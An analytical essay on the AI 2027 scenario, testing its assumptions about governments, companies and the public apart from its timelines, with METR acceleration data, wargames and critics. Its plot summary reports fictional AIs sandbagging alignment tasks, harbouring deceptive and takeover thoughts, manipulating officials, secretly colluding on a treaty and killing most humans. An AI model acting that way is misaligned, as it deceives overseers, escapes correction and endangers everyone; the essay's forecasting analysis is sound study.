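# AI 2027's assumptions about government, companies and the public: do they hold up, whatever its timelines?

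## What does AI 2027 assume about society?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research and automates that research during 2027. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a small committee of executives and officials stays in control and most people grow rich.

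A large part of the text is a capability timeline, a forecast of when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. The plot also rests on social assumptions, which are claims about how people, companies and governments behave once AI has reached some level of ability. The authors had to decide, for example, whether a President who learns of a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans would nationalise the company that built it. (In the scenario he considers it and holds off.)

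The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits four people with AI 2027's content. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI until 2024. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student and former AI policy fellow, specialises in forecasting chip production. Scott Alexander then rewrote their material in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as a part-time volunteer and takes no credit for the forecast.

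AI 2027 grew out of "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He had meant to continue his predictions up to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, he wrote in a launch note reproduced by Manuel, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander thinks the old post held up remarkably well. He says its mistakes included predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda.

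The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time, starting from the present day and asking what would happen next. The first period ran to mid-2025, and they continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on role-playing exercises and comments from outside reviewers. They reached the race ending first and thought it was the most plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, starting from the same branching point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control.

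*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. The introduction on the AI Futures Project's website for the scenario gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". In the appendices, the authors say they don't endorse many of their characters' choices, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They promised policy recommendations in later work, and have since written another scenario, *AI 2040*.

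They were also quite uncertain about the dates. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. The authors consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could base it on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. By October 2027 in the scenario, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

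### The AI systems in the story

AI 2027 calls its leading American company OpenBrain, a made-up name meant to avoid singling out a real firm, and calls the Chinese counterpart DeepCent. OpenBrain's successive models run from Agent-1 to Agent-5. AI 2027 tracks them with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain does in one week the research that would take a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out gains from using more computing power ("compute"), which AI 2027 assumes make up about half of all AI progress, so a multiplier of 4 only about doubles the overall pace.

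Agent-1 is a coding assistant that works well under careful management. It gives a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 by the end of the year. Agent-2 raises this to 3 in January 2027, when every OpenBrain researcher is in effect managing a team of AIs. Agent-3, which arrives in March, codes better than the best human engineers. Its multiplier starts at 4 and rises to 10 in June and 25 in August. Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies running together give a multiplier of 50. In the race ending, Agent-5 follows in November and superintelligence in December. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the plot gives a multiplier of 2,000 for the superintelligence stage. AI 2027's account of how society responds assumes this whole path.

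### From the first contract to the leaked memo

OpenBrain starts with a small lead of three to nine months over its American rivals. In early 2026 several of them match its public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Safety researchers had long warned that AI able to automate AI research would be dangerous, because people could lose track of what was happening inside the companies. Around this time, OpenBrain's executives cite the same danger as a reason to tell the public less. Because the models are also best at research, public understanding of the frontier falls further and further behind.

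In mid-2026, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party persuade the General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, that he can no longer ignore the AI race. He begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. Researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, which soon has almost half of the country's AI-relevant compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a single secure zone beside a nuclear power plant. China still has only about 12% of the world's AI compute, so its intelligence agencies also plan to steal an OpenBrain model. They expect to get one good chance, and wonder whether to wait for a better model than Agent-1.

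By late 2026 Americans accept that AI is "the next big thing" and disagree about how big. The stock market has risen 30% over the year. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn very well, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. The Department of Defense quietly begins to contract OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. Slow procurement holds the integration back. (The authors later changed this sentence. In the current web version the department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" such contracts.)

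In January 2027, OpenBrain decides for the first time to keep a model, Agent-2, to itself. The official reason is safety, since the model might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there if it escaped. The company also wants to focus on internal research. Knowledge of what Agent-2 can do stays inside the "silo", AI 2027's term for the small group of staff and officials who know the newest model's full abilities. AI 2027 puts 200 people from OpenBrain in the silo, including 140 who work on capabilities and 10 who work on alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers intend). Another 50 come from government: 15 from the White House, 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, and 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The silo also contains several Chinese spies.

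In February OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council and other agencies. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because, AI 2027 says, only that branch could now stop it. A footnote describes Congress and the courts as too slow, "too divided and/or deferential to POTUS", and too poorly informed to do so. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

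Hacking catches the officials' attention, because thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. When someone suggests nationalisation, the President's advisers from the tech industry tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. Alexander explains this scene in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expects governments to become frightened of AI hacking before AI bioweapons, and to treat the companies like uranium miners, watching them closely but leaving them private.

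The stricter terms come too late to stop Chinese agents from copying Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. The US and China both reposition forces around Taiwan.

Through the spring, the government uses its contract with OpenBrain to tighten its control of the company. From May, anyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their positions. Officials see the sympathisers as potential whistleblowers. America's allies don't know about any of this. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external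 release as deployment, so it doesn't show the institute the newest models, which it keeps in-house.

The first large public shock comes in July. The trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January and press for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it has enough support from the President to ignore them. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. External evaluators, who had the model for a week before its release, found that with some further training on public data it could guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon. As long as the model runs only on OpenBrain's servers, its resistance to misuse keeps terrorists from getting much out of it.

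In AI 2027, consumers and businesses take up the new model eagerly, and 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI "a close friend". But OpenBrain remains unpopular, and people still see AI as a "Big Tech plot to steal their jobs". 25% of people approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, which gives it a net approval of −35%. By August, its net approval is heading for −40%.

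The White House knows how unpopular AI is but goes on because it believes the alternative is a catastrophic loss to China. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the booming stock market. The mood inside the silo is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. Officials tighten export controls on chips and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They give Britain and the other Five Eyes intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

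US officials also draw up contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' datacentres and raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Another is for military strikes on Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the US government prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese overtures lead to no agreement.

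Then OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where they don't belong. The team wants to shelve the model and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

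In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first hears of Agent-4. The backlash is enormous, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed it. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The economic damage is still modest. AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created some new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only 1% over the year. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

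### The Committee's vote and the two endings

The administration was already nervous before the leak, and now it worries about a rogue AI, job losses, and a private company with too much power. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when the company's employees protest.

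Researchers who fear Agent-4 ask the Committee to stop all internal use of it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The Committee splits 6–4 in both endings, but the majority sides with the worried researchers in one and with their opponents in the other.

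In the race ending, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own ends. By November, China is three months behind and desperate. Its leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

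Agent-5 gains influence by ordinary means. It gives senior officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress better advice than any human could, and it trades favours. Most people with access to it talk to it for hours a day. AI 2027 deliberately does not rely on superhuman persuasion here, and its authors think the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 Agent-5 manages the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs, and those who had warned about AI are mocked. The US and China put AI in charge of weapons and factories because they fear each other. In 2029 their AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves the AIs, and in mid-2030 the successor they have built together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

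In the slowdown ending, a majority of the Oversight Committee votes to reassess because of immense public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and builds a series of replacements, Safer-1 to Safer-4, the first of which reason in English that people can read. Meanwhile, to protect the American lead, the President uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five main trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. AI 2027 calls this soft nationalisation, because the government gains control through contracts, committees and pressure without taking ownership. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and controls the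 most capable AIs in the country.

AI dominates the 2028 election campaign. In March most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. The Vice President is running for President and tells voters that the administration prevented a dangerous superintelligence. The Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly from idealism and partly because some members might otherwise go to the press. In May the government releases a smaller version of Safer-4, secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI. A treaty with China follows in July. It too results from a private bargain between the two countries' AIs, but this time the American AI reports all of it to the White House. Support for the Vice President recovers and he wins easily. By 2030 the AIs have helped to bring down the Chinese Communist Party without bloodshed, and countries are joining a world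 government under obvious American control.

AI 2027 leaves open whether the Committee ever gives up its power. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and control might then spread to the public. Others might prefer to keep their power, and would have a superintelligence to advise them on how to do it. Alexander summarises the scenario as power ending up by default with a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and executive-branch officials, which he calls "technofeudalism". Speaking for himself and not the team, he also concluded from the project that if events move this fast, there will be no time for grassroots campaigns or safety legislation, and the outcome will depend on a company's leadership, its alignment team and how much its ordinary employees are willing to complain.

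### Social claims that events can check

Each claim below has a date, and most have a number. The last column gives OpenBrain's most advanced internal model at that date and its progress multiplier.

| Date in the scenario | Social claim | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Rival American companies are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain | Agent-1 in development |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research; almost 50% of its AI compute works for one collective | Agent-1, 1.5x to 2x |
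| Late 2026 | 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington | Agent-1, 2x |
| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense begins to contract OpenBrain directly | Agent-1, 2x |
| January 2027 | Only 200 company staff and 50 officials know what the newest model can do | Agent-2, 3x |
| February 2027 | AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list; China steals the leading model's weights | Agent-2, 3x |
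| May 2027 | Staff who work on the models need security clearances within 2 months; allies remain uninformed | Agent-3, 4x to 10x |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval is −35%; 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend | Agent-3, 10x to 25x |
| August 2027 | The White House plans to use the DPA, if necessary, to raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50% | Agent-3, 25x |
| October 2027 | After a leak, 20% of Americans name AI the most important problem | Agent-4, 50x |
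| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs of 2024; unemployment is up 1% in a year | Agent-4, 50x |
| October 2027 | A joint committee of company leaders and officials decides by 6–4 whether to slow down | Agent-4, 50x |
| March 2028 (slowdown ending) | AI is the first thing on voters' minds; OpenBrain's net approval is about −20% | Safer-3, 200x |

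## How can these assumptions be tested separately from the timelines?

Most of the social claims in AI 2027 are conditional predictions of what an institution will do if AI reaches a certain level of capability. For example, once a model can hack almost as well as the best humans, the President tightens the developer's contract and leaves the company in private hands. The date when AI reaches that level is a separate question, which AI 2027 answers with its capability timeline.

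The claim about the President could therefore fail with the timeline exactly right. The model could arrive in February 2027 and he could nationalise the company that week. The claim could also hold with the timeline badly wrong, if the model arrived in 2033 and some later President behaved as the scenario's does. The chance of a political event by a given date is roughly the chance that AI gets to the necessary level by then, multiplied by the chance of the event given that level:

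P(event by date) ≈ P(level by date) × P(event | level)

Someone who puts the first factor at 5% hasn't yet said anything about the second, which is where the politics comes in.

### Two ways to grade a prediction

In the scenario, an anti-AI protest brings 10,000 people to Washington in late 2026. Grading by date means checking at the end of 2026 whether such a protest has taken place. Grading by capability means checking when AI reaches the level that the scenario pairs with the protest (Agent-1, with a progress multiplier of 2).

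Grading predictions by date is much easier, and a forecaster can't evade it. But if AI develops more slowly than forecast, the date is an unfair test of a conditional claim, since nobody should expect a backlash over lost jobs before AI can do those jobs. Grading by capability fixes this, but the forecaster can always answer that AI isn't capable enough yet. It also needs an agreed measure of AI capability, and as of December 2026 there isn't a good one.

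Voters react to the AI models they can use or read about, while the White House reacts to what companies show it in private. In the scenario, the gap between public and internal models grows from early 2026 onwards. An opinion poll should therefore be matched to the best public model, and a presidential decision to the best internal one. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) took a step in this direction by separately estimating how much public and internal models speed up software research. The project had earlier used a single number for both.

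These assumptions can't be tested entirely separately from the timelines, because the schedules of elections, budgets and court cases don't depend on AI progress. OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to the Oversight Committee's vote in nine months, and the claim that Congress is too slow to intervene is much more plausible over nine months than over five years. Claims like this depend on both how capable AI becomes and how quickly it gets there.

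The timeline also depends on politics. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming the opposite. The team then settled on forecasting what happens if AI goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible choice, but it makes the published dates conditional on one of the disputed social assumptions, that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

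### How fast has AI moved compared with the scenario?

The authors' own dates changed a lot within a year. Their new forecasting model, released in December 2025 and described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment published in early 2026, estimates how fast reality moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Aggregating the quantitative predictions by category gave about 65%. Averaging all 15 individually gave 75%, but the paper treats that figure as less reliable because seven of them were about computing power. It judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. An exception was the social assumption that OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months, since the top American companies were actually zero to two months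 apart.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. By its own assessment, the team did better on coding than on China or the public. Its biggest error concerned salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. The survey it had picked to track salience showed no movement. The team also thought it would have heard by then if the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects, so it judged that the events of the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", hadn't happened. The previous chapter, on the automation of coding, had held up very well.

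The authors had written that AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier, whatever their survey showed. A reader objected in the comments that such impressions come disproportionately from people who react to AI news at all. One author agreed that, knowing nothing else, people should trust the metric over the team's impressions, but suggested also looking at other measures, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic risks.

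The same author passed on a suggestion that public awareness shouldn't have counted towards the pace of AI, because capabilities don't speed up or slow down with it. Leaving awareness out would have made reality look closer to the scenario's schedule. Excluding it from a measure of AI's pace is right unless public anger changes policy, as it does in the slowdown ending, where public pressure helps persuade the Oversight Committee to reassess Agent-4.

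Then, in November, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and going through internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

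*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

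Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Grading by capability will keep having this problem, because the people who know the capability level best have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

Anthropic's safety policy also contains a conditional claim. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a threshold the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models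 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which they placed five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down substantially. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They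 also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

Other forecasters had thought such a speedup unlikely. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 8%. METR would now not be surprised by a speedup of up to three times at a single company in 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples of other people revising their views after METR's 2026 report, though many sceptics remain.

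Anyone who set the political scenes aside in January 2026 because the timeline had slipped would have had to return to them in November, which is a good practical reason to grade the scenes separately from the timeline.

### What should have happened by now?

In a footnote on March 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the pace of overall AI progress. Only the algorithmic half of progress speeds up, so overall progress is 4 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2.5 times as fast, which they round down. A multiplier of only 3 would exactly double the pace, and OpenBrain has that in January.

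The same sum can turn any overall speed-up S into a multiplier, 2S − 1, and so into a place in the story:

| Overall speed-up | What the figure stands for | Implied multiplier | When OpenBrain gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.6 | During 2026 |
| 1.4 | All developers included | 1.8 | During 2026 |
| 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's share | 2.4 | Around the turn of 2027 |
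| 2 | METR's main estimate | 3 | January 2027 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 5 | Spring 2027 |

By the end of 2026 in the scenario, China has begun to nationalise AI research, the Department of Defense has contracted OpenBrain directly, and the protesters have demonstrated in Washington. These events are due now, both by the scenario's own dates and by most rows of the table.

The scenario's predictions for February 2027 are hard to test separately from its timelines. In that month, AI becomes the administration's second priority, a staffer writes a memo on nationalisation, Chinese agents steal Agent-2, the White House adds military personnel to the company's security team, and the two countries move forces around Taiwan. With an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, the table puts the real world around the scenario's New Year, so China still has a month or two to steal a model. Lifland and colleagues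 put the same 1.7 five months ahead of the scenario, at April 2027, which makes the theft two months late. They must be using a conversion in which each increase in the multiplier adds less to overall progress. Whether the predicted theft is late therefore depends on how AI research is modelled.

The measures aren't strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines its multiplier relative to research by humans alone, whereas METR compared one company's benchmark growth with that company's earlier growth. Hiring more people or buying more chips would raise METR's number but not the multiplier, and METR's guess of 80% is only a rough correction for those effects.

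Cotra shows how much the size of AI's speed-up depends on what is measured. If AI alone has doubled the pace of overall progress, algorithmic progress must be more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times on reasonable assumptions. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. The labour speed-up must be larger still, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter about equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, which raises her estimate to around 10. That is close to the figure Anthropic's staff informally report, about 12.

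The same situation can therefore be described as 2x, 3x or 10x. A reader who compared the staff's figure of 12 with OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 could wrongly conclude that we have already reached June 2027 in the story, and that researchers should therefore need security clearances by now.

I would mark a social prediction wrong only if AI has passed the relevant capability level, by every reasonable way of comparing real progress with the scenario's, and the institution still hasn't acted or has done something else. By that standard, it is just starting to become possible to grade the scenario's events for late 2026, and grading those for February 2027 should wait.

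### What do the political scenes rest on?

AI 2027 comes with five research supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. None is about politics, though two touch on it: the compute supplement estimates China's share of the world's chips, and the security supplement covers the theft of model weights. The takeoff forecast gives a median and an 80% interval for the time between one AI milestone and the next. The scenario's net approval of −35% and its 6–4 vote have no similar estimates behind them.

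The remaining sources are experience, judgement and games. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play governments, companies and other parties, and got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on governance and on technical questions. They also list experience at OpenAI among their sources. That experience helps more with the scenes inside the company than with those in the White House.

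AI 2027 openly acknowledges some of its guesswork. In the scenario, the Pentagon's deal with OpenBrain is an "Other Transaction Authority" contract, but a footnote explains that the authors aren't at all confident in this detail and "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness". Many of the other political details are probably best read as illustrative guesses too.

A similar and older game, Intelligence Rising, gives a better idea of how such exercises work. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that much shorter versions don't work, and that he and his colleagues find the board game more instructive than the online one.

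The facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years, almost 200 hours in total. They found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The few players who had both the resources to affect the outcome and an understanding of the risks could do a great deal of good or harm. These findings fit the race ending of AI 2027 quite well, which is some evidence that its picture of a race isn't peculiar to the people who wrote it.

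But the rules of a game partly determine its results. The usual line-up in Intelligence Rising has no team for Congress, the courts or voters, so unless the facilitator brings them in, players can't find out whether one of them would have stopped the race. The organisers can also fix the politics at the start. A player in the AI Futures Project's own exercises has described one that began with a US executive branch much more worried about AI, and more competent, than people expect the real one to be. Starting this way is useful for exploring what such a government could do, but it provides no evidence of how likely such a government is.

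The research institute RAND runs exercises that come closer to testing conditional claims. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a single scenario, Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security. According to RAND, each exercise opens with an acute crisis that is also a sign that transformative AI is coming. Someone leads the discussion as National Security Advisor, staff present possible courses of action, and the group recommends one to the President.

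RAND was right to fix the level of AI and ask what officials would do. Running the same crisis four times also gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the participants. A count of how often the White House nationalised the company across the 25 AI 2027 exercises would be similarly useful, but the scenario doesn't include one. However, RAND's exercise ends with a recommendation. The most important decisions in AI 2027 are often the President's own, such as deferring to his advisers from the tech industry or turning down a treaty with China, and a committee of experts is a poor guide to what a particular politician will do with its advice.

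Games like these are good for finding moves that nobody had thought of and exposing plans that depend on someone else's cooperation, but bad for estimating probabilities. The players have no careers or voters to lose, they decide in minutes what would take a real government weeks, and they usually come because they are already interested in AI. The 25 games also had the same organisers, so they are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. I think they show that the political scenes in AI 2027 are possible and consistent with each other, but they provide little evidence of how likely those scenes are.

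### Long chains and missing shocks

One objection to AI 2027 is that a story this detailed is unlikely to happen in full, even if each step is likely. Suppose it needs six things to happen: the President leaves OpenBrain private, China steals the weights, a whistleblower leaks the memo, the company and government form a joint committee, a majority of the committee votes to carry on, and the President refuses a treaty. If each has a generous 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Even at 90% each, it is only 53%.

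In an August interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses in detail even when each is unlikely. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't make AI 2027's scenario more probable.

A stronger reply is that other events can lead to the same outcome. If each of the six steps has a substitute that works half the time when the original fails, then each step or its substitute happens with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and all six do with probability 38%. Max Harms, speaking only for himself, gives a real example in his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He doubts that China will have stolen an Agent-2 model by February 2027. But he finds it plausible that China will have begun to nationalise its AI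 companies by then, that American intelligence will notice, and that Washington will react much as it does in the scenario, so the theft doesn't matter much to the story.

This reply works well for steps with obvious substitutes, but less well for the assumption that nobody stops the race. For that to hold, Congress, the courts, the President, the public, the company's employees and foreign governments must all fail to stop it. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the race would continue only 53% of the time. Extra paths make an outcome more likely, but it isn't obvious that more paths lead to the race continuing than to it being stopped.

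Harms's main complaint is that the scenario is "unrealistically smooth". AI 2027 builds its story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next event, which he compares to planning a building project on the assumption that every stage goes normally. This leaves out disruptions such as a President putting huge tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a great power invading its neighbour, a crucial chief executive turning out to be a criminal, or Congress passing some wild regulation. Each is unlikely, so adding any one of them would make the story less probable, but something of the sort will almost certainly happen. He thinks such events can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. In his view, this is why a story told one plausible step at a time has humans losing control at the end of 2027, although the median story probably gets there around 2030 or 2031. His own single most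 likely date is 2028.

He makes this point about the timeline, but I think it is a stronger objection to the political assumptions. Most scandals would distract a White House without stopping a chip factory. AI 2027 does put whatever crisis is under way at the top of the administration's list, and suggests an arms build-up around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or some domestic upheaval, but the crisis then has no effect on anything else in the scenario. Harms doesn't believe that AI will be Donald Trump's second priority in February 2027, and thinks Trump may do nothing if other matters distract him.

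Shocks could also make people react to AI sooner. Harms expects most people to change their minds about AI gradually unless there is a big event like the release of ChatGPT. In AI 2027, the backlash doesn't come until October 2027, but a serious AI accident could bring it forward by a year. A story without shocks probably understates how distracted a government can be and how suddenly it can become alarmed.

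### Which critics accept the timelines?

Harms is especially useful because he more or less shares AI 2027's dates, so his disagreements are about how people will behave. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, accepts fast progress for the sake of argument but disputes how the rest of the world would respond. Others object to the forecast itself. The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked the models behind the timeline, and Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, questioned how realistic the forecast is. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expected much weaker AI at the end of 2027. Even if these critics are right about the dates, the social assumptions could still be correct.

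| View of the timelines | Critic | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accepts them | Harms | The story has no shocks, a single front-runner and too sane a world |
| Grants them for argument's sake | Buterin | The rest of the world would not stand still |
| Rejects them or the method behind them | titotal, Marcus, *My AI Predictions for 2027* | AI will not advance this fast, or the forecast gives no good reason to think so |

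## Would the White House decide alone, with Congress, courts and states on the sidelines?

AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, deferential or ill-informed to stop OpenBrain. The footnote mentions the states only as an obstacle. A friendly White House could pre-empt their laws, overriding them with federal ones.

After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and in the slowdown ending it also passes COVID-style payments to displaced workers, but none of this stops anything. In 2028 the opposition's presidential candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, which satisfies most of the public.

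The courts matter more than the footnote suggests. No judge rules against anyone in AI 2027, but twice the people in charge make concessions that keep disputes out of court. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a government takeover of the trailing companies' datacentres would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. In the slowdown ending, the takeover works because those executives agree not to sue and accept token payments. The Oversight Committee also gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly because Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee chose the election's winner.

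According to the footnote, nobody outside the executive branch can stop OpenBrain's internal work in time, and the White House can keep state laws from hindering the company. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Why the President might face little resistance

Speed is the best argument that the White House would decide alone. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee votes only eight months after OpenBrain's briefing on Agent-2, whereas American law usually takes decades to settle who regulates a new technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* gives the example of electricity, which reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935.

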